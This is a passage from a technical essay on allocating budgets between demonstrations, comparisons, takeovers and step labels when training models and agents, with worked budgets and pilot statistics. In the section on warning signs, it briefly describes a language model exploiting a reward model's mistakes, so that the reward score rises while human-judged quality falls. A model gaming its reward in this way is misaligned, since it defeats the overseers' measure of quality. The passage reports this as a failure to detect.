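With an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, that is about 11 wrong steps out of 50 and 37 out of 100. An agent that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.5 wrong steps out of 50 and 1 out of 100. Foster and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth in their bound by measuring error over whole trajectories and limiting the total reward.

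Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in software agents. They compared the histories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models built up on the same ten problems. Other researchers had trained both models to imitate Claude. The gap between the models' histories and Claude's narrowed slightly until about the tenth turn, grew sharply until the thirtieth and kept growing after that.

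The classic remedy is Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011:

1. Train the agent on demonstrations.
2. Let the agent attempt the task, with the expert taking some of the actions.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every situation that came up, whoever was acting.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat with the expert acting less often.

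With DAgger, the agent learns what to do after its own mistakes. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error then grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the task.

DAgger was designed for an expert who can answer at every step, which is a lot of work for a person. In the 50-step task, someone would have to read the whole trajectory and work out 50 actions, which could take longer than giving a demonstration. Later versions such as HG-DAgger therefore let a person watch and take over only when the agent gets into trouble. Unlike the emergency stops tested in small gridworlds, a takeover also shows what the agent should have done.

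### Takeovers by people

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RaC* that robots trained on ordinary demonstrations stop improving while still far from reliable. Even when trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised models put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time. Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. In DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68% of episodes.

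In this method, people give a round of full demonstrations, then watch the trained robot and take over when it seems about to fail. The person moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task, which ends the episode. Moving back makes no progress on the task, but it teaches the robot to try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always reset itself, it will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time.

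The method did better than earlier work on three real two-armed tasks and a simulated one, with a tenth of the collection time. The earlier systems differed in other ways too, so the takeovers may not account for the whole tenfold reduction. However, success also rose faster with added data than it did with full demonstrations or with takeovers that skipped the return to a familiar position. This is the best evidence here that the better kind of human feedback shifts from demonstrations to takeovers as a collection grows.

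Real takeovers are less tidy than the one in the 50-step example. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted when they would. Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. A team therefore shouldn't treat every action before a takeover as approved, or every action during one as ideal. *Q-OIL* instead gave the robot a small bonus for corrected actions, which encouraged it to explore them while it kept learning from success and failure.

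Filming people as they recover from failures with their own hands can provide more examples for the same working time than having them steer a robot. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), filming produced about ten times as many accepted episodes per hour. The films don't contain robot movements, so training still required some robot recoveries.

### Language-model agents with a model as the expert

Lauffer and colleagues ran an experiment similar to a budget sweep for language-model agents, but the expert was a stronger model rather than a human. A student model started on a software bug, and the expert took over at a random turn within the first 30. The researchers kept only trajectories whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. The table gives the percentage of 500 real software problems that a 32-billion-parameter student solved.

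| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the mixtures' lead over demonstrations alone is plausible but not certain. Training the student on its own successful attempts made it much worse.

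Li and colleagues compared similar methods on smaller student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their version of DAgger switched between the student and the expert from turn to turn.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the expert's demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
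| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

They also varied the amount of data for the smaller student and tested it on 100 of the problems. SFT's success rate peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger's reached 20% with 3,000 samples and 26% with more. Demonstrations seem to stop helping at a lower success rate than corrections do, though scores on 100 problems have a standard error of about 4 points.

Outcome labels did poorly partly because the students rarely succeeded. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. A group of four contains both successes and failures only 28% of the time if the agent succeeds on 8% of attempts, compared with 88% of the time if it succeeds on half. Outcome labels should therefore become more useful as the agent improves. The comparison was also uneven, because GRPO used 293 tasks and the other methods drew on 2,338.

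Evidence from human demonstrations is more limited. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), training on human demonstrations alone raised an agent's score from 14.9 to 17.2. When a stronger model added nine alternative actions at every step of the same demonstrations, the score reached 36.0. The experiment varied only the number of synthetic actions, so it doesn't show the effect of collecting more human demonstrations.

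In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 trajectories in which people worked alongside a web agent. Some people supervised from a distance, while others shared the work or took it over entirely, so a team that relies on takeovers from ordinary users will get many from some people and few from others. Guo and colleagues used the data to predict when people would step in, which made the agent more useful to them. They did not test how much the agent could learn from the corrections.

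None of these studies compares human demonstrations, outcome labels, step labels and takeovers for a language-model agent at several budgets. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the best kind of feedback for single answers changes at about 1,000 examples, but that figure can't be used to predict where the change occurs for agents, since one trajectory can contain 50 decisions.

### Labels on steps or on outcomes

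In the 50-step example, labelling every step takes 30 minutes and judging only the outcome takes 20. Step labels are therefore worth the extra time if they reduce the number of trajectories needed by more than a third. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also considers labels at regular intervals. Labelling every fifth step would take 22 minutes, since the annotator still has to read all 50 steps.

Theory doesn't settle whether the saving is that large. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that learning from outcomes need not take substantially more data than learning from steps if the trajectories cover the relevant situations well. When an agent keeps failing in the same way, its trajectories don't cover them well.

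Outcomes also reveal less about individual steps in agent tasks than in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges trained only on whether their final verdict was right. The training made them 2.5 to 5.4 points better at finding the first error in an agent's trajectory, a smaller and less consistent gain than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, in which case no single step is wrong, whereas a wrong proof contains a wrong line.

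People also have trouble finding the step that caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students tried to identify this step in each failed trajectory. Two students chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps within five of each other in 50.3%, but their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A team that buys one such label per trajectory will get many wrong ones, and having a second annotator check them doubles the cost.

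Agreement was much higher in *Failure as a Process* (2026), with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels on coding agents. But both annotators started from labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted, and sharing a draft probably raised their agreement.

### Comparisons with reasons, measured in minutes

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) measured feedback by the minutes a person spent on it. The task was a car-racing game in which the car should cover as much track as possible without driving on the grass. The researchers first trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for five minutes to produce material to judge.

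The person then gave one of several kinds of feedback. For sparse labels, they marked single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. For comparisons, they chose between two clips of 20 steps each. In the version with justifications, they first said whether each clip was safe and chose between them only if both were.

| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers in 20 minutes | Used for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
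| Sparse label | 1.66 | 723 | 2,205 answers, 61 minutes |
| Comparison | 7.09 | 169 | 500 answers, 59 minutes |
| Comparison with justification | 7.88 | 152 | 500 answers, 66 minutes |

From 20 minutes on, every version with comparisons led to considerably better driving than sparse labels did, although the person gave only about a quarter as many answers. For safety, which meant keeping the car off the grass, only comparisons with justifications stood out after 40 minutes, and ordinary comparisons had no clear advantage over sparse labels.

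The justifications change the target that the reward model is trained to match. If only one clip is safe, its target probability of being preferred is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is only 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, while a target of 1 pushes the rewards apart without limit. The reward model therefore learns a much lower reward for driving on the grass than for driving slowly.

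Because of that caution, the car slowed down for turns and covered less track. So even at the same budget, the best choice of feedback depends on whether the team cares more about speed or safety. The method also needs accurate safety answers. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

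One person gave most of the feedback, and each model drove only ten times. A model trained on a second person's answers drove similarly and spent no steps on the grass. Short clips suit this game because anyone can see when a car is on the grass, whereas 20 steps of a software task may not show whether a change was right.

### Naming the respect in which one trajectory is better

Comparing whole trajectories avoids that problem, but when each trajectory has a different fault, the annotator can only guess which fault matters more. For example, one robot may serve toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

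Freeform Preference Learning, which Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, introduced, lets the annotator compare two trajectories in several respects, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. A single reward model reads the name of each respect $a_k$ along with the video. Its loss for a pair of trajectories adds up one Bradley–Terry term per respect:

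$$-\sum_{k}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau_{w,k}\mid a_k)-r_\phi(\tau_{l,k}\mid a_k)\big)$$

Here $\tau_{w,k}$ is the trajectory that won in respect $a_k$ and $\tau_{l,k}$ is the one that lost, so the winner can differ between respects. The robot then learns to reproduce trajectories given their scores, and at deployment the user asks for high scores.

The table shows success rates on four real tasks. In both versions of the ordinary method, annotators made one overall choice per pair. The first version used as many pairs as the new method, and the second used about as many answers as the new method.

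| Task | Imitating successful trajectories | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | Named respects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Named respects scored an average of 38 points higher than the next-best method. The individual figures are rough because each method had only 20 attempts at each task, but the average lead is too large to be due to chance.

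The new method also keeps its lead when annotation time is counted. Each answer took about 1.85 times as long when annotators gave only one per pair of videos instead of several. If they give five, a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as it does with one answer, so the new method took more time than the version with the same pairs. But it took less time than the version with more pairs and still did far better.

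Naming the respects in which trajectories differ may also help locate good and bad steps. In one table-setting trajectory, the reward for each item rose around when the robot placed it. By contrast, the reward model trained on overall choices gave a large reward near the end, when the robot had completed nothing. Torne and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

Annotators first focused on whether each fold happened at all, then on wrinkles and alignment as the robot became more reliable. A team collecting feedback in rounds should therefore expect to change its questions. Torne and colleagues used only one amount of feedback per task, so they could not tell whether the lead over overall choices grows or shrinks with the budget.

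### What automatic checks leave for people

When a program can test the result, as with much software, nobody needs to pay a person for an outcome label. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between trustworthy checks, which are hard to exploit but give little information about individual steps, and learned rewards for each step, which give more information but can be biased or exploited. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, adds that a single final reward becomes a noisier signal about each step as tasks get longer.

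A trajectory that passes the tests isn't always worth imitating. Some agents in the study by Lauffer and colleagues read the same files over and over and still fixed the bug. Only 3.6% of the larger model's training trajectories had such loops, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A simple program could filter out these loops, so people are more useful for finding faults that nobody has written a check for.

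They can also write a rubric, a list of points that a good trajectory should satisfy, such as reproducing the bug before changing any code. A model then uses the rubric to grade individual steps. *TRCA* (2026) takes this approach to avoid collecting large numbers of human step labels. Suppose the rubric takes five hours to write and test, reading a trajectory takes 20 minutes, and a person then checks one trajectory in ten. With 17 or more trajectories, this takes less human time than reading them all, provided the model grades well enough to be useful.

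Where people still label steps, a model can suggest which ones to check. The failed trajectories in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which would take someone over three hours to read at an ordinary pace. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore proposed a few places where each search might have gone wrong, and annotators confirmed, moved or rejected them. People should also read a random sample of trajectories in full to catch errors the model missed.

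## Planning a collection: the pilot, the split and three worked budgets

Published experiments put the change of ranking at different budgets, and some find none, so a team can't simply copy a split from one of them. It can measure its own error curves on a small scale before committing the rest of the money:

1. Choose the measure of success and set aside test prompts that nobody will train on.
2. Work out the price of a usable item in each format.
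3. Collect two or three formats on the same prompts.
4. Train on several amounts of each format, with repeated runs.
5. Plot error against money spent, with the uncertainty at each point.
6. Make a first purchase that leaves much of the budget unspent.
7. Review the results at a point fixed in advance, and then decide how to spend the rest.

### The test and the pilot

Planning starts with the measure of success, because that choice can decide the result. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Their experts wrote 150 test prompts after data collection ended, then judged pairs of answers without knowing which model produced which. They could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both failed. The trained model usually won, but its answers averaged 340 words against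 the baseline's 152, and longer answers tended to win. Some of that length was intentional, since the guidelines asked for context. A team should record the length of every answer so that it can tell whether the answers improved or only got longer.

With 300 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Comparing two formats prompt by prompt reduces this error, since a hard prompt is usually hard for both. Repeating the training doesn't reduce it, because every run is tested on the same prompts.

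Suppose that a demonstration costs \$25, a comparison costs \$5 (both invented prices) and the budget is \$50,000. A pilot could collect one demonstration and five comparisons for each of 160 prompts, at a cost of \$4,000 per format. Using the same prompts for both formats keeps differences in prompt difficulty from being mistaken for differences between the formats. The team then trains on \$500, \$1,000, \$2,000 and \$4,000 worth of each format (20 to 160 demonstrations or 100 to 800 comparisons).

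The pilot should also test a mixture at each level. Its demonstrations and comparisons should come from different halves of the prompts, because Raghavendra and colleagues got weaker results when the two shared prompts. Five runs of each option at each level make 60 runs, which would cost about \$120 at the roughly \$2 per run that Wang, Verma and colleagues paid to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The pilot's annotation costs \$8,000, but the items count towards the final collection.

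*Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) follows a similar plan for classifying data from motion sensors, with ten training sizes, several random subsets at each size and one fixed test set. Using several subsets matters because small collections differ a lot from one another. At the pilot's largest size, the only subset is the whole pool, so the runs differ only in the randomness of training and the error bars are too narrow. Drawing the items with replacement gives a more realistic spread.

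### Telling a crossover from noise

Small pilots easily produce false crossovers. If two formats are equally good at all four sizes, chance decides which one leads at each size. The lead then changes at least once in 14 of the 16 possible sequences, and exactly once in six of them, as it would in a real crossover.

Showing a real crossover requires each format to have a clear lead at a different budget. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be luck. If demonstrations lead by 6 points at \$500 and comparisons lead by 1 point at \$4,000, the gap has closed, but the 1-point lead is too small to show whether the ranking has changed.

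The team can also resample its runs many times, refit both curves each time and note where they cross. If the middle 90% of the crossings fall between \$3,000 and \$60,000, a team with \$50,000 doesn't know which side of the crossing its budget is on. The most convincing check is to buy new items at a budget beyond the apparent crossing and see whether the predicted format wins.

### Why a pilot forecasts badly

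Going from \$4,000 of comparisons to \$37,500 means extrapolating more than ninefold. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) tested forecasts of this kind on 64 medical prediction tasks, with five pilots of 30 people for each. The forecasts were of the rank correlation that a full study would reach, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Ordinary curve fitting missed by 0.260 on average, barely better than the 0.274 from assuming that the full study would do no better than the pilot. A method that had learned the usual shape of the curves from earlier tasks missed by 0.180.

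A team with results from earlier collections should therefore use them. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review, likewise reports that the accuracy of extrapolation varies and that results were better when researchers added similar outside data to the pilot.

Some curves are easier to predict. For chest X-ray classification, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that the curve's slope at about 50 examples strongly predicted its eventual plateau. But all of these studies are medical, and each uses only one kind of label, whereas forecasting a crossover between two kinds requires a curve for each.

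It is also risky to drop a format because it loses at the smallest size. *LCDB 1.1* tests successive halving, which tries every option on a little data and keeps discarding the weaker ones. It struggled when the learning curves often crossed, and did better when it started from 59 examples instead of fewer. Comparisons may need far more than that. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. This pilot has only 800, so a flat curve for comparisons would be weak evidence against them.

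A quick check is to fit each curve without the largest data size and see how well it predicts the result at that size. If a curve is off by 5 points when extrapolated to twice the data, it is not reliable at ten times the data.

For these reasons I would not let a forecast commit more than about half the money.

In the \$50,000 example, the team might pause after collecting 500 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons, which cost \$25,000 including the pilot. It should write down beforehand which results would change the plan. For example, if adding the comparisons to the demonstrations raises the win rate by less than 4 points, the team would spend the next \$5,000 on 200 more demonstrations.

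### Which format to collect first

Most of the evidence favours collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later, because people can compare only what the model writes. The ice cream invitations showed that a model learns little from comparisons when no draft is close to the target, and the cold start in mathematics suggests the same.

Comparisons also go out of date as the model changes, so it is better to buy them in batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training at Meta, each with new comparisons and new SFT data. Meta trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. To select comparisons this way, a team has to record which version of the model wrote each answer. Some of Meta's annotators also edited the winning answer, which gave a ranking of three answers from one sitting. The edited answer could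 also serve as a demonstration.

A team can skip demonstrations when the model already does the task. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) started from a strong open model and used reinforcement learning on expert-built software tasks, with no supervised stage. The model's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. The experts' work went into building automatically graded tasks, so the result shows that demonstrations were unnecessary there, but not that comparisons would have worked as well.

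People who can't write a good answer may still be able to approve one written by a model. In the collection by Sencar and colleagues, 543 of the 2,782 demonstrations were model answers that the experts adopted word for word. If the model's best drafts are poor, the team needs a stronger model to write drafts before paying for either format.

Sencar's team also reversed the usual order. Seven experts put questions to three models at once and marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, and then wrote, edited or approved a good answer to it. Pairing good answers with rejected ones gave 5,386 comparisons without a separate round of annotation.

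The demonstrations helped much more than those comparisons did. The model trained with the demonstrations won 51.3% of judgements against the baseline and lost 14.4%. Adding the comparisons gave 28.0% wins and 20.9% losses against the model without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In 91% of the pairs, the winner was an expert's answer, usually one the model had already seen in SFT, so the pairs may have added little. They cost almost nothing, but they probably can't replace fresh comparisons between the trained model's own drafts.

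### What recent pipelines used

Companies seldom reveal how much human data they buy. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the documentation of six model families from five companies and criticised recent releases for not disclosing how the companies collect human feedback.

Publicly funded projects are more open. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe a family of Polish models and break down the training data by origin. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) adds that hired annotators wrote the human part from scratch or adapted it from open datasets. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the size of the public training sets for Olmo, an open American model family.

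| Source | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sencar and colleagues | 2,782 | 5,386 | Experts wrote or edited 2,239 demonstrations and judged the answers |
| Kocoń and colleagues | 77,574 | About 100,000 | People wrote or adapted 38,106 demonstrations and ranked or rated answers |
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | The counts do not separate human work from model output |

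Sencar's team added its data to a much larger general collection, so its row isn't a complete plan. The other two rows don't show the best split either, because neither project chose its numbers by testing alternatives at a fixed cost.

In Nvidia's recent pipelines, other models write most of the demonstrations. For the chat examples in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a reward model picked the best of several answers from another company's model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) refreshed the chat data with answers from newer models.

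Human judgement enters these pipelines mainly through comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on synthetic safety data, the public HelpSteer3 data and some of a set of 140,000 comparisons from users of the Arena website. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture, and newly collected preference data was added for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The reliance on comparisons is probably due to models now writing good demonstrations cheaply, rather than to the large budgets themselves.

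### Three worked budgets

The table uses invented prices of \$25 per demonstration and \$5 per comparison. In the last column, a comparison costs \$10, as it might if a team paid for two labels per pair, so the price ratio falls from 5:1 to 2.5:1. The budgets exclude testing.

| Budget | Share spent on demonstrations | Purchase at \$5 a comparison | Purchase at \$10 a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
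| \$2,000 | All | 80 demonstrations | 80 demonstrations |
| \$50,000 | A quarter | 500 demonstrations, 7,500 comparisons | 500 demonstrations, 3,750 comparisons |
| \$1,000,000 | A tenth | 4,000 demonstrations, 180,000 comparisons | 4,000 demonstrations, 90,000 comparisons |

With \$2,000, a proper pilot would use up the budget. The case for buying only demonstrations rests on Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Their smallest collections had 100 examples, so 80 demonstrations would fall just below the tested range. Their main results also measure budgets in items rather than dollars, whereas \$2,000 could buy either 80 demonstrations or 50 demonstrations and 150 comparisons. They did simulate different price ratios, but only for two tasks and one model. The team should first try putting a few of its 80 texts in a strong model's prompt,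 which may make training unnecessary.

A quarter of a \$50,000 budget buys 500 demonstrations, which are only 6% of the 8,000 examples. A share that small was enough to ease the cold start in mathematics, but Raghavendra's team tested a 25% share of examples much more widely. Their collection of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons would also cost exactly \$50,000 at these prices. It roughly matched, on three of four tasks, a larger collection that would cost \$400,000.

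That alternative has more direct support than the split in the table. A team that stops to review at 500 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons can still choose either one. It should buy the extra 750 demonstrations if the pilot's demonstration curve is still improving quickly, and otherwise spend the money on comparisons.

With \$1,000,000, the evidence supports the direction of the split but not its exact numbers. The 184,000 examples are nine times the size of the largest collection Raghavendra's team tested. Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down a reward further than unlimited demonstrations, but only for simple rewards and teachers who never make mistakes. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2*, which offers some practical support.

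Returns may be small at this scale. If the best reachable reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as Aouad and colleagues found, raising M from 7,500 to 180,000 comparisons increases that quantity by only 16%. The team should therefore spend the money in rounds. It could start with 2,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons for \$100,000, then run up to five rounds of 400 demonstrations and 34,000 comparisons for \$180,000 each. When the gain from a round no longer justifies its cost, the team can stop or send the clear pairs to an AI labeller.

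Halving the price gap affects the middle budget most. At \$2,000, it simply strengthens the case for demonstrations. At \$1,000,000, it halves the number of comparisons, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ falls by only 3%. At \$50,000, the collection of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons would cost \$68,750, so staying within the budget at the same proportions means collecting about 909 demonstrations and 2,727 comparisons.

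Mixtures also become worthwhile at a somewhat higher budget. Suppose again that 250 demonstrations and 750 comparisons teach as much as 1,000 demonstrations, which cost \$25,000. The mixture costs \$10,000 at the original prices and \$13,750 after the change, so it is still cheaper. The simulations by Raghavendra's team at price ratios of 5:1 and 2:1, on either side of the new ratio, support this.

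### Signs that a collection is going wrong

If the curve flattens after SFT, the team should have people compare the model's outputs blind with new demonstrations. If the two are about equally good, the model has matched the people writing the demonstrations, and the budget is better spent on comparisons. If people still clearly prefer the demonstrations, the new items may be repeating the old ones. One of the three groups in Sencar's project wrote by far the most repetitive prompts, and the trained model improved least on test prompts from that group's leader. Repetition may not be the reason, because the same group also took almost half its demonstrations directly from models.

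A reward model can keep agreeing with annotators while the outputs get worse. Teams usually measure that agreement on old drafts, but the language model is now writing new ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes. When this happens, the reward score rises while the win rate in blind human tests falls. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports more of this as models grew, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the model it scored. The team trained a larger reward model on more data, and after each round they looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. A smaller team can stop training earlier and buy comparisons of the newest outputs.

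A "both fail" option shows when both answers in a comparison are bad, which is hard to spot if annotators have to pick a winner. Kocoń's team had annotators rank four answers and write their own if none was satisfactory, so a comparison of bad answers still produced a demonstration. If annotators reject both answers in, say, a fifth of the pairs for some kind of prompt, the project should go back to collecting demonstrations for that kind.

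The opposite problem appears later. Over 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rose sharply as the model improved. Harder prompts or more varied drafts may help. If they don't, annotators will mostly be guessing in further comparisons.

Annotators can also become careless or gradually change how they read the guidelines. Kocoń and colleagues tested annotators on 100 items with known answers and admitted only those who agreed closely enough with experts. Senior reviewers then watched for inconsistent ratings and frequent skipping. The project capped skipping at 40% for rankings and 5% for ratings.

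Mixing items with known answers into the regular work shows whether an annotator's accuracy is drifting. An annotator who normally gets 85% of them right will vary by about 6 points from one set of 40 to the next, so a fall to 70% is worth discussing with the annotator, while a fall to 80% is within the normal variation. Annotators can disagree on individual prompts and still agree on which models are better overall. The three senior experts who judged Sencar's models agreed only slightly on individual prompts, with a kappa of 0.14, yet each of them preferred the trained models overall.
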